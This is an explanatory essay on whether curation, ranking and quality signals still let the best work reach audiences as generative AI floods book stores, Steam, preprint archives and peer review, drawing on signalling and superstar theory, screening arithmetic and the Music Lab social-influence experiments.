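# Whether curation and ranking can still surface quality when AI multiplies the supply of content

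## What it means for quality to surface

Online stores, research archives and open software projects receive far more items than any one person can examine, so each needs a way to sort them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has made many of those items much easier to create, but the people who sort them have no more time than before. A game store that once took in a hundred new titles a week may now take in several hundred, while its customers have no more free time to play them. An archive of preprints (research papers posted publicly before peer review) gets more submissions for the same pool of readers and referees. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software has more pull requests (changes that other programmers propose) to review. The question is whether the best work still reaches the people who would value it.

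Output has already surged in several fields. The number of new e-books appearing on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). Steam, a large online store for computer games, adds about sixty releases a day, according to *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (2026). *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that roughly one in five of Steam's 2025 releases disclosed some use of generative AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists who draft with large language models (LLMs, AI systems that are trained on text and can write and assess prose and code) produce between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on field and background. In software, *Writing Code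 vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports strong gains in the writing of code and a moderate increase in new apps.

### Curation, ranking and signals

In *curation*, people or institutions decide what to admit, publish or recommend. A librarian who buys forty of the year's thousands of novels is curating. *Ranking* puts items in order for an audience, usually with an algorithm that uses popularity, ratings or a prediction of what each person will like. Search results are a familiar example. Most platforms do both, like a bookshop where a buyer picks the stock and the staff arrange a bestseller table.

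Curators and algorithms can't examine every item in full, so they rely on *quality signals*, which are easy to observe and help them estimate quality. Polished prose, download counts and reviewers' scores are examples, as is a university degree on a job application. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such a signal carries information. A degree separates capable applicants from less capable ones only if it is harder for the less capable to get, counting time, effort and money together. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about getting one, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Fluent academic writing used to be harder for some authors than for others. An LLM makes it equally easy for all of them, which puts Spence's condition in doubt and is one reason Kusumegi and colleagues examined the complexity of the writing in preprints.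 The *validity* of a signal is its correlation with quality, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).

When people use popularity to choose something, they also make it more popular. A busy restaurant draws in passers-by, who make it busier, while an equally good one across the road stays empty. This is called *cumulative advantage*, where early success makes later success more likely, whatever the item's quality. Steam has some of this feedback by design. According to Steamworks, the documentation that Steam's owner, Valve, writes for developers, the exposure of a game in Early Access (a programme for launching unfinished games) depends on how customers are responding to it, including whether they buy it. Valve also says it wants new games to have a chance to find an audience, and describes the front page as a balancing act between this and showing games that customers are already responding to.

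A *superstar market* is one in which a few items take most of the sales or attention. In pop music, for example, a handful of singers sell in the millions while thousands of competent ones sell very little. This concentration does not show whether the best singers are on top. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) gives two explanations for it. Small differences in quality may lead to large differences in success, in which case the winners are better than the rest. Or people may copy one another, in which case a rerun of the same market could produce different winners. The *unpredictability of success* is how much the same item's success would vary across such reruns.

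### What counts as quality

Waldfogel (2017) argues in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* that quality in music, books, film and television cannot be measured directly, so he relies on ratings by experts and the public and on what people consume. Other studies use their own proxies. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever induces people to buy a book, and they estimate it by counting reader ratings. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among listeners who could not see others' choices. For preprints, Kusumegi and colleagues use later publication in the peer-reviewed literature. Demirer and colleagues use app-store ratings and downloads, which Quartz (2026) describes as indirect measures. Studies of reviewers can use experts' scores, and code can be checked more strictly, by whether it passes a given set of tests.

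These measures can disagree about the same item. More seriously, several of them mix quality with success. If a study infers quality from ratings, it will count a superb book that nobody opens as a bad one, because the book has no ratings. Such a study can establish how many new books readers took up, but it can detect almost none of the good books they missed, which matter most here. Review counts on Steam have the same problem. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* reports that industry trackers treat 500 reviews as a sign of broad visibility, but a visible game is not necessarily a good one. The choices of independent listeners come closer to separating quality from success, because no song benefits from early popularity, though they reflect only the taste of the listeners who took part.

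### Four separate questions

Arguments about AI and the flood of new material often run together four questions that can have different answers:

- Does average quality fall?
- Does the *kth-best* item, meaning the item at a fixed rank such as the 200th best, get better or worse?
- Does a good item still have the same chance of reaching an audience?
- Do cheap signals still predict quality?

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. A store receives ten new games in a month, and testers with unlimited time score them 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of ten. Then production becomes cheap and thirty games arrive in a month. Ten have the same scores as before. Of the other twenty, one scores 8, two score 7 and seventeen score 2.

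| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New games | 10 | 30 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Best game | 9 | 9 |
| Third-best game | 7 | 8 |
| Fifth-best game | 5 | 7 |
| Games scoring 7 or more | 3 | 6 |

Average quality has dropped by almost a third, but a player with time for the five best games is better off because the fifth best now scores 7 instead of 5. The best game is no better than before, so a player who buys only one game a month gains nothing.

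The result depends on comparing products at a fixed rank rather than a fixed percentile. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that the product at the 90th percentile is the 100th best when 1,000 products enter and the 200th best when 2,000 do. In the invented store, the top tenth used to be one game, which scored 9. It is now three games, the weakest of which scores 8. Quality at the bottom of the top tenth has therefore fallen, even though quality at third place has risen.

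All of this assumes that players know which games are good. Suppose instead that they depend on the store's reviewers, who have time to play five games a month and choose them by their trailers. In the first month, five games had polished trailers, including all three good games (those scoring 7 or more). The reviewers played those five and so found every good game.

The effect of the surge depends on how hard it is to make a polished trailer. If it still takes skill, perhaps ten of the thirty games have one, including all six good games. Reviewers who pick five of those ten at random will find three good games on average, as many as before. Players who follow the reviews are no worse off, but developers of good games are, because each good game's chance of a review has fallen from 100% to 50%.

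Now suppose AI makes polished trailers easy, and twenty-five of the thirty games have one, again including all six good games. Five games picked at random from those twenty-five include 1.2 good ones on average, and each good game has a one-in-five chance of a review. Counting a good game as 1 and any other as 0, the validity of a polished trailer has fallen from 0.65 to 0.22. The store holds twice as many good games as before, but its reviewers find fewer than half as many. Cumulative advantage could then widen the gap, since the one or two good games that happened to get reviews would collect the early sales that bring further exposure.

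### From gatekeeping to sorting afterwards

The invented store lets every game in and sorts them later. Most digital platforms had adopted this approach well before generative AI. In *Broadcast Institutions, Community Values* (2002), the internet writer Clay Shirky wrote that broadcasters "filter, then publish", while communities "publish, then filter" (quoted in the blog post *Broadcasting vs. community*). He gave the example of a dinner party, where guests do not submit their remarks to the hosts for approval before speaking.

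Waldfogel traces this change in the media industries. A record label used to pick an artist, pay for the recording, secure airplay and ship the discs. An industry federation put the cost at $1 million for a new artist's album. With digital distribution, an artist could put a song on iTunes for about $10. As late as 2006, an author hoping for commercial success needed an agent, who turned down most manuscripts, and then an editor at a major publishing house. From 2007, authors could upload a manuscript to Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing and sell it in many countries without an agent or editor. In American television, the three national networks had room for about 25 new series a year until around 1990. Waldfogel describes channel capacity as effectively unlimited since online video arrived.

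The capacity to sort works after publication also grew, though unevenly. Newspapers and magazines published roughly 50,000 book reviews a year, many covering the same titles. By 2014 the readers' site Goodreads held 10 million user reviews of 700,000 titles. In Waldfogel's account, promotion remained hard for people working alone or on a small scale, even after production and distribution had become cheap.

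Valve gradually gave up most of its control over which games its Steam store sold. According to Kotaku, Valve didn't have the staff to hand-select every game, so it set up Greenlight, which let users vote on which games to admit. Valve charged developers $100 to submit, to deter joke entries. It then replaced Greenlight with Steam Direct, which dropped the community vote, according to TechPowerUp. In June 2018, Valve announced that it would allow everything except illegal material and "straight up trolling". *Valve Says It’s Going to ‘Allow Everything’ on Its Steam Store* (Segarra, 2018) quotes the company as saying it wanted to spend less effort policing what should be on Steam and more on tools that let customers control what they see.

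Mistakes about quality are easier to correct when works are ranked after publication than when editors decide what gets published. If an editor wrongly rejects a good manuscript, the public never sees it, and usually nobody learns of the mistake. If an algorithm ranks a good book too low, the book stays on sale, and a few readers may still find it and tell others. This correction depends on someone spending the time to look. That work shifts from paid editors to the audience, whose early members try unproven works on behalf of everyone who comes later.

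Journals still send papers to referees, and software maintainers still review pull requests before accepting them. A surge of submissions therefore adds work for the small number of people who must accept or reject each item, whereas in a store it crowds the rankings.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Economic theory can show which outcomes follow from which assumptions, for example how large a rise in the number of items would make up for a given fall in their average quality. The actual sizes of the rise and the fall have to come from data.

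Controlled experiments can run the same market several times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real market. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned participants to separate "worlds" that offered identical songs, all starting with no downloads, so differences between the worlds showed how unpredictable success was. Their market had only 48 songs, and participants could not share opinions. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising, critics and media attention.

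Studies of real markets cover actual buyers and millions of items, but they observe only one history, in which many things changed at once. Researchers must also work out which items AI helped to make. Reimers and Waldfogel ran detection software on samples of text from the books. On Steam, developers disclose AI use themselves. Valve enforces the disclosure rule loosely, so *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* treats the counts as minimums.

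Tests of evaluators give the most direct evidence on whether signals still predict quality. Researchers take items whose quality they have established in some other way, have human reviewers or an *LLM judge* (an LLM that scores, compares or reviews items) evaluate them, and measure how well the scores predict that quality. A test on a fixed set of items cannot show how authors will adapt once they learn what the judge rewards.

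When a platform caps submissions, charges a fee or bans AI-generated material, researchers can get further evidence by comparing what came in before and after the rule. But platforms tend to adopt such rules during a surge in submissions, when much else is changing, so researchers can seldom isolate the rule's effect. There is also usually no record of how good the excluded items were.

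## What economic theory predicts when production becomes cheap

An economist modeling a market assigns each item a number for quality instead of measuring it, which makes it easy to see whether the best items reach an audience. The models below differ mainly in how much buyers, editors and reviewers know about quality, and in whether cheaper production changes what people make or only how much of it.

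### Stars with and without talent

Sherwin Rosen gave the best-known explanation of superstar markets in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which Adler summarises in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). In Rosen's explanation, artists differ in talent, audiences know who is best, and copying a performance costs almost nothing. Before recording, even the best singer could perform for only a limited number of people, so lesser singers found audiences too. Once everyone can hear the best singer cheaply, most people choose her, and a small advantage in talent becomes a large advantage in earnings.

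Talent and cheap copying may not be enough to produce those earnings. Adler simplifies an example by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot. Each of two listeners would pay up to $1 to hear artist A and up to $2 to hear the better artist B. Without copying, A sells to one listener for $1 and B sells to the other for $2. With free copying, B could sell to both, but if she charged $1.50 each, A could win them over by charging 25 cents. Competition holds B's price to $1, so she still earns $2 from the two listeners. Borghans and Groot concluded that audiences must also value seeing "the best". Adler thinks "most popular" fits the argument better, because a low price can make up for a lack of talent but not for a lack of popularity.

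In Adler's own theory, proposed in 1985, many artists have enough talent to be stars. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the work, and they learn by listening, talking to friends and reading the press. *A handbook of cultural economics* describes art consumption as "positively addictive" for this reason. Friends and newspapers mostly discuss popular artists, so each person does better by choosing what others have chosen. The first choices are random, but one artist happens to get more of them, others switch to her, and she becomes a star. An artist can also improve her chances by buying copies of her own book or paying a disc jockey to play her song.

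Adler's theory also implies that audiences will misjudge unknown artists. People enjoy the star's work more because they know it well, and they conclude that the unknown artist "is not as good". A fair comparison would need listeners who knew both artists equally well, which is rarely true of the ordinary audiences who supply ratings.

The two theories disagree about what happens when many more people can produce. In Rosen's theory, a newcomer as good as the star can take the market by charging slightly less, while a crowd of weaker newcomers makes no difference because audiences know they are weaker. In Adler's, the equally good newcomer fails even at a lower price, and extra entrants mostly add to the number of talented people without an audience.

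Glenn MacDonald's *The Economics of Rising Stars* (1988) offers a middle position, which Adler also describes. Each performance is either good or bad, and talented artists give good ones more often. Weak performers drop out, so a good record is evidence of talent, and equally talented artists do equally well. On this logic, an influx of weak beginners would lower what audiences expect from any unknown artist, and fewer people would pay to try one.

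### How an early lead grows

Quality and luck can operate together. Suppose people choose one after another, and the chance that the next person picks item i is proportional to

qᵢ(nᵢ + a)

where qᵢ is the item's quality, nᵢ is the number of people who have already chosen it, and a is a constant that gives new items some chance.

If two items have qualities of 1.2 and 1, and a is 1, the first person picks the better item with a probability of 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%. If that happens, its weight doubles to 2.4, and its chance of being picked next is 2.4/3.4, or 70.6%. If the first person picks the other item, the better item's chance of being picked next is 1.2/3.2, or 37.5%. The first person's choice therefore changes the better item's chance by 33 percentage points, while its higher quality initially put it less than five points above an even chance.

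Under this formula the better item eventually pulls ahead for good, but it can take a very long time. The worse item still leads after 999 choices in about 23% of runs, and after a million choices in about 7%. If popularity counted for more, for example if the formula squared the term in brackets, the worse item could keep its lead forever.

The effect of early choices depends heavily on the constant a. When a is 100, the better item's chance of winning the second choice is 54.8% if it won the first and 54.3% if it lost, so one early choice hardly matters. A store can raise a by showing new items to many people regardless of their sales so far.

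A good item is hurt both by arriving late and by having many rivals. If a is 1 again and the item of quality 1.2 arrives when a rival of quality 1 already has 100 buyers, the next buyer has a 1.2% chance of choosing it. The chance is the same if it arrives along with 99 other new items of quality 1, none of which has any buyers yet. Cheap production makes the second situation more common.

### Why free entry can pay

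The strongest economic case for letting anyone publish starts from the fact that nobody can reliably predict which creative works will succeed. Reimers and Waldfogel describe new products as draws from an urn. If lower costs allow more draws from the same urn, the number of excellent works will rise. Aguiar and Waldfogel had already applied this argument to digital music.

The size of the benefit depends on how well gatekeepers predict what readers will like. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 manuscripts would delight readers, and publishers have room for 100. Publishers who choose at random will publish two of the 20 on average, so a store open to all manuscripts puts 18 more on sale. Publishers with perfect judgement will publish all 20, so the open store adds only 900 books that few people want.

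*Why Slop Matters* (2026) also argues that everyone would enjoy some material that nobody makes because too few others want it. If a guide to a small town's footpaths costs $2,000 to write and earns $2 a copy, it needs 1,000 buyers to break even. If it costs $20 to write, it needs ten. A work like this can then be worth having even if it ranks far below the best, provided those ten people can find it.

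Both arguments cover what is on sale, but not whether buyers find the 20 good manuscripts. Generative AI may also change the mix of manuscripts in the urn. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that if the books it produces are of low average quality and all much alike, none will be excellent, however many people use it.

### The kth-best item in a flood

Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate the effect of many more, but on average worse, books with two bell curves. Before AI, 200,000 books have qualities drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Afterwards there are a million books, with the same spread but a mean of −0.5. They use the example to show that quality at a given rank can rise while quality at every percentile falls. With their numbers, this is true at most ranks but not at the very top:

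| Rank | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|
| 20th best | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| 200th best | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 2,000th best | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| 20,000th best | 1.28 | 1.55 |

The increase in books improves quality only below roughly rank 700. A normal distribution thins out faster and faster towards its upper end, so a lower mean removes a larger share of the very best books than of the fairly good ones. The 0.5 fall in the mean cuts the proportion of books scoring above 3.09 about sixfold, so fewer books score that high even when there are five times as many in total. It cuts the proportion above 2.33 only about fourfold, so the number of books above that score rises.

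Someone who reads the 200 best new books of the year would therefore be slightly worse off, but someone who reads widely within a specialised genre would be better off, because they go much further down the overall list.

This result depends on the whole distribution moving down, including the best writers' books. Reimers and Waldfogel note that the new supply may be a mixture, in which human authors go on writing much as before and AI-assisted books are added to theirs. In that case quality cannot fall at any rank, because adding books to a list never makes the 200th-best book, or the book at any other rank, worse. Suppose the original 200,000 books remain and 800,000 more arrive with a mean of −0.625, which again makes the overall mean −0.5. The 200th-best book then improves from 3.09 to about 3.19. Quality at a given rank can fall if AI drives good writers out of the market or leads them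 to write worse books.

The spread in the new books' quality matters even more than the average. If the 800,000 added books had the same mean of −0.625 but half the spread, the best of them would typically score about 1.8, and none would be likely to reach the top 2,000.

Reimers and Waldfogel value the whole selection with a standard model of consumer choice called the plain logit. The benefit to each consumer is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the quality of each book and the sum covers every book on sale. With the figures from the illustration, the sum roughly triples and the benefit rises by about 9%, even though the 200 best books have become slightly worse. But the formula assumes that consumers know about all one million books and can compare them without effort, so every extra book adds a little value and none makes the good ones harder to find.

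### Filters and thin ratings

When people have to search, extra items can do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are good, and a quick check, such as reading the first page, passes 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones. About 47% of the items that pass are good. If supply triples and every added item is bad, that share falls to about 22%. If the bad items also get better at passing the check, so that 20% of them get through, it falls to about 12%.

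| | Good items that pass | Bad items that pass | Share of passing items that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 3,000 items | 80 | 290 | 22% |
| 3,000 items, weaker check | 80 | 580 | 12% |

The same 80 good items pass the check in every case, so a reader who can examine everything that passes still finds them all, but with more work. A reader with time for only 170 items used to find all 80 and now finds about 37, or about 21 if the check has also weakened. For 47% of passing items to be good again, the check would have to pass only 3% of bad items.

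Multiplying odds gives the same answers more quickly. Before the check, there is one good item for every nine bad ones. The check passes good items at eight times the rate of bad ones, so the odds afterwards are 8 to 9. Adding bad items lowers the odds before the check, and making bad items look more like good ones lowers the multiplier. If AI doubled the number of good items and quadrupled the number of bad ones, the multiplier would have to rise from 8 to 16 to keep the final odds the same.

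If the added items are as good on average as the old ones, 47% of the items that pass are still good, and the reader loses nothing. The producers lose, as in the hypothetical game store, because each good item's chance of reaching a reader who has time for 170 items falls from 80% to 27%.

Ratings by early customers are another way to sort, but each item gets fewer of them when there are more items. Suppose customers are willing to try new items 30,000 times in total. Each item gets 30 ratings if there are 1,000 items, but only ten if there are 3,000. The typical error of an average rating is s/√n, where s is how much individual ratings vary and n is how many there are, so cutting n to a third raises the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If individual ratings vary by one star, the error grows from 0.18 to 0.32 stars. If the items' true qualities vary by half a star, the validity of the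 average rating falls from 0.94 to 0.85.

A platform can limit this loss by dividing trials unequally. It could give each of the 3,000 items five trials, then use the remaining 15,000 on the 500 that did best. Each of those would end up with 35 ratings, more than it would have had before the supply grew. However, some good items will get poor ratings from their first five customers and receive no more trials. If customers choose for themselves, they will tend to try items that are already popular, which may leave most new items with no ratings.

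### When a signal stops working

Spence illustrated his condition for a useful signal with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker will not reach the threshold if 2 − y\* is less than 1, that is, if y\* is above 1. A stronger worker will reach it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

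Now suppose a new tool cuts both groups' costs to a tenth. Employers can still separate the groups with any threshold between 10 and 20, and stronger workers spend as much in total as before. The signal therefore still works when production is cheaper, as long as employers can ask for ten times as much. They can for some signals, such as the amount of working software in a portfolio, but a cover letter cannot be ten times as polished.

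If the tool makes costs equal for both groups, no threshold can separate them. The tool may instead lower weaker workers' costs nearly to the stronger group's level. If their cost falls from y to 0.55y while the stronger group's stays at y/2, only a threshold between 1.82 and 2 separates the groups. The least a stronger worker can spend to stand out then rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Standing out raises her pay by 1, so her largest possible net gain falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

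Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, obtains a similar result in a fuller model. People of high or low ability can produce a written application, with or without paid AI help, and can also take a supervised work trial, where AI is less useful. The employer can't see who used AI. AI help reduces effort for everyone, but more for people of low ability. Employers may still be able to tell the groups apart, but only because people of high ability produce much more impressive applications, and the extra effort can exceed the effort AI saves. If standing out isn't worth it and the work trial is too short to distinguish the groups, both may submit the same application.

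Vaccari assumes that ability is fixed and that the application has value only as a signal. These assumptions fit a cover letter better than a novel or a program, where extra effort may produce something the audience wants.

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from an online labour market. Before LLMs, a signal one standard deviation stronger in an applicant's proposal was associated with the same increase in the chance of being hired as a bid $26 lower. The paper then estimates a Spence-style signalling model and sets the cost of writing to zero for everybody, which removes the signal entirely. This equal-cost case may overstate the loss wherever able people still write better with AI than others do.

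### Models of AI-generated supply

Many of the formal models from 2025 and 2026 deal with peer review, where volunteers with limited time evaluate papers. Several hold that time fixed. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulates a wave of AI-assisted papers arriving at journals that publish no more than before, and finds large backlogs and extreme rates of rejection without review. It acknowledges that much of this would go away if journals could grow along with submissions. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) assumes that reviewers' judgements become less accurate as papers outnumber them. Even a moderate loss of accuracy lowers the quality of accepted papers by 14% in the model.

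AI can also save reviewers time, but according to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), this reduces review delays only if the capacity it frees exceeds the work that extra submissions create. If a tool cut the human time per paper by 30%, for example, delays would shrink only if submissions rose by less than 43%. AI may also make it less useful to consult several referees. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* cites work by Joshua Gans in which every referee reads the same AI report. The referees then tend to make the same mistakes, so an editor learns less from each additional one.

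In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) lets the amount of reviewing vary. Researchers know how good their own work is, but editors see only a paper's scope, a feature that takes effort to produce and raises the paper's potential value. An editor announces how closely reviewers will examine papers of each scope, and reviewers give more time when they expect their reviewing to establish more knowledge.

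A paper's scope separates strong researchers from weak ones, as education separates workers in Spence's model, because weaker researchers find it harder to imitate ambitious work. As AI makes imitation easier, the editor has to demand broader papers to maintain the same separation. Broader papers take longer to check, and eventually no finite amount of reviewing time is enough. The editor must then treat strong and weak papers more alike. More scrutiny goes to weak papers, each hour of reviewing verifies less, and reviewers offer fewer hours. Beyond some point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and may reduce it, even though the editor makes the best possible use of the information she has.

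Achim then changes one assumption and lets the editor observe quality directly. In that case, cheaper production never reduces verified knowledge or reviewing time, and it may increase both. This is the clearest evidence in these models that the damage comes from the editor's inability to observe quality and not from volume alone.

The bottleneck also depends on how hard it is to check ambitious work. Achim assumes that the reviewing time needed to establish a given amount of value grows without limit as scope increases. That is plausible for a wide-ranging historical argument, but less so for a program that an automatic test can check in seconds, whatever its size. A fall in verified knowledge does not necessarily make society worse off overall, because researchers also use fewer resources to produce papers.

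*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) considers limiting how many papers each person may submit. If authors know which of their papers is best, the limit gives them a reason to send that one, and the journal does not have to judge quality or detect AI. The argument fails for authors who can't rank their own work.

Other models track how producers and audiences change their behavior over time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers who either check carefully or judge by superficial features. When production becomes easier, authors switch to work designed to get accepted while most reviewers are still careful, so exploratory research can start to decline before anyone notices a problem with reviewing. Enough audits, or enough reward for careful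 reviewing, can reverse the decline. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not how likely it is.

*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audiences. Producers put effort into quality only if audiences can tell the difference, so a flood of content that makes good items harder to identify can remove the reason to make them. If that happens, the best items get worse, which could not happen if new items were simply added to the old ones.

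Models of consumer markets give more varied results. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) assumes that AI replaces labour in low-quality work but only assists it in high-quality work. In the model, low-quality material therefore becomes relatively cheap to produce, and producers make too much of it.

In a second model, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, give each consumer a benefit of

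θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the item's quality, θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, p is the price and D is the total amount of AI-generated material. The last term is a penalty for having to cope with all that material, with β and η setting its size. When β is 0.5, more AI material always increases total welfare. When β is 2.5 or more, further growth sharply reduces it.

The second model leaves the main question open because the penalty is an assumption. The penalty depends only on how much AI material exists, so it would be the same in a store that hid almost all of that material from customers as in one that hid none. Zhang and Zhang also assume that AI-made items can't exceed a certain quality, which excludes them from the top ranks from the start. Their simulation shows some human creators surviving and others leaving, but they chose its settings to produce this result.

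*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models what happens when AI makes it easier to search for products rather than to produce them. Consumers inspect more products, later consumers learn from their experience, and everyone does better in the long run if prices stay the same. The model leaves out sellers' attempts to manipulate what searchers see, which favours an optimistic result. It also holds product quality fixed, which could bias the result either way, because better search may reward sellers for improving their products but may also intensify price competition and cut their margins.

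### The assumptions that decide the answer

*The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) concludes that none of AI's effects in its model is good or bad under all conditions. A large increase in papers lowers the share that are good, but AI assistance may let reviewers read more papers or judge them better. The same is true of the other models taken together, and their results depend mostly on a few assumptions.

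If existing producers keep making work of the same quality, cheap production cannot make the 200th-best item worse, and the dispute is only about whether people can find it. Anyone who predicts that the best work itself will decline has to explain why good producers would leave or try less hard. The effect also depends on how much the new items vary in quality. Uniformly mediocre books add nothing at the top, but a million mostly poor ones could add a lot if a few were excellent.

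In these models, whether people can still find good items depends on whether checking becomes easier along with producing. Achim's results reverse when editors can observe quality, and the odds in the screening example recover if the check becomes selective enough. This is a reason to expect outcomes to differ by field. Programmers can run tests on code, and listeners can judge a song in minutes, but an expert may need days to find the flaw in a research paper.

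Whether a new item gets a fair chance then depends on how much attention goes to items without a record. The constant a in the cumulative advantage formula represents this attention, and a platform can influence it through what it shows to whom. The formula takes the effects of quality and popularity on choice as known, but researchers have to measure them by observing people choose with and without information about what others chose.

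## Experiments that released the same songs into parallel worlds

Salganik and colleagues used Music Lab, a website that offered free songs by little-known bands, to measure how quality and popularity affect people's choices. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them American teenagers recruited through a youth website called Bolt.

Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs, listing only titles and band names. They clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, chose whether to download it, and went back to the menu. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked but averaged fewer than four. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

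The website randomly sent 20% of participants to an independent world, where they saw nothing about anyone else's choices. It divided the rest equally among eight other worlds, which showed how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with a different display each time. In each run, about 700 people entered each of the eight worlds and about 1,400 entered the independent one.

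In this section, quality means a song's share of all downloads in the independent world. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, prefer the term "appeal".

### The grid and the sorted list

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a random order for each participant. In the eight worlds with counts, the number of downloads appeared beside each song. In the second experiment, the songs in those worlds appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. In each experiment, the independent world had the same layout as the other worlds, but with no counts and in random order.

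Sorting the songs greatly affected which ones people listened to. According to Salganik and Watts, participants who saw counts in the grid had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted list, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

The researchers measured the inequality of success with the Gini coefficient:

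G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

where mᵢ is song i's share of downloads and S is the number of songs. G is 0 if every song has the same share, and it approaches 1 as one song takes everything. If a quarter of the songs had no downloads and the rest shared them equally, G would be 0.25. If half had none, it would be 0.5.

In the independent worlds, inequality (G) was 0.24 for the grid and 0.19 for the list. In the worlds with counts, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 for the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 for the list. Every sorted world was therefore more unequal than any unsorted one.

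To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers compared its market share in each of the 28 pairs of the eight worlds and averaged the differences. If there were only three worlds and a song took 2%, 5% and 9% of downloads in them, the differences would be 3, 4 and 7 percentage points, and the song's unpredictability would be their average, about 4.7 points. The unpredictability for an experiment is the average over all 48 songs.

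Worlds would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody, because any two groups of 700 people vary a little by chance. Salganik and colleagues estimated this chance variation by randomly splitting the independent world into two halves, measuring the difference between them, and repeating this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds with counts differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted list than with the grid, although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

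The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, so knowing more about the songs or the audiences could not have explained these differences. The differences came from which songs happened to get downloads early.

### How closely success followed quality

Better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share. The same song might take a respectable share in one world and an enormous share in another. Songs of middling quality varied most in rank, because they had room to move up or down.

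Salganik and Watts give the example of "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante. With the sorted list, it finished in the bottom half of the chart in six worlds and in the top half in the other two. Someone who saw only one of those two worlds might have concluded that teenagers liked acoustic ballads.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used the original data to calculate the correlation between success and quality. This correlation, which measures the validity of popularity as a signal of quality, was 0.74 for the grid and 0.56 for the list. Squaring these figures shows that quality can account for about 55% of the variation in success for the grid and 31% for the list.

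With the grid, the choices of the first 30 people in each world predicted everyone else's much less accurately than quality did, but with the list they predicted them more accurately than quality did.

| | Grid | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Inequality (G), independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality (G), worlds with counts | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
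| Correlation of success with quality | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of first 30 people's choices with later ones | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The effect of early luck partly wore off. Hashemi and colleagues split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, as the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt had done with the same data. The later half matched the independent ranking more closely than the earlier half in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the list.

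Salganik and Watts also imagined an executive forecasting the market share of every song in a sorted world. Guessing that all 48 songs will do equally well gives a total error of 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 2. Using the shares from the independent world instead reduces the error by only 16%, to 0.65.

That figure probably understates how much the executive could know. The forecast copies the independent shares exactly, but popular songs predictably take a larger share when the list is sorted, and an experienced executive would allow for this. The worlds were also small, with an average of about 21 downloads per song in a sorted world, so chance alone would produce an error of roughly 0.2 even if nobody saw any download counts. Most of the 0.65 must still come from showing download counts and sorting by them.

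The download counts were accurate and helped people find songs that others liked. But the more people relied on them, the less the final counts reflected independent opinions. Salganik and Watts make the same point about bestseller lists, which help each reader but make the market more unequal and less predictable.

### A different audience

In 2005 the researchers repeated the sorted-list experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated earlier study. This group was older, more international and more male than the Bolt audience. It was also smaller, so the researchers used only two worlds with counts and one independent world.

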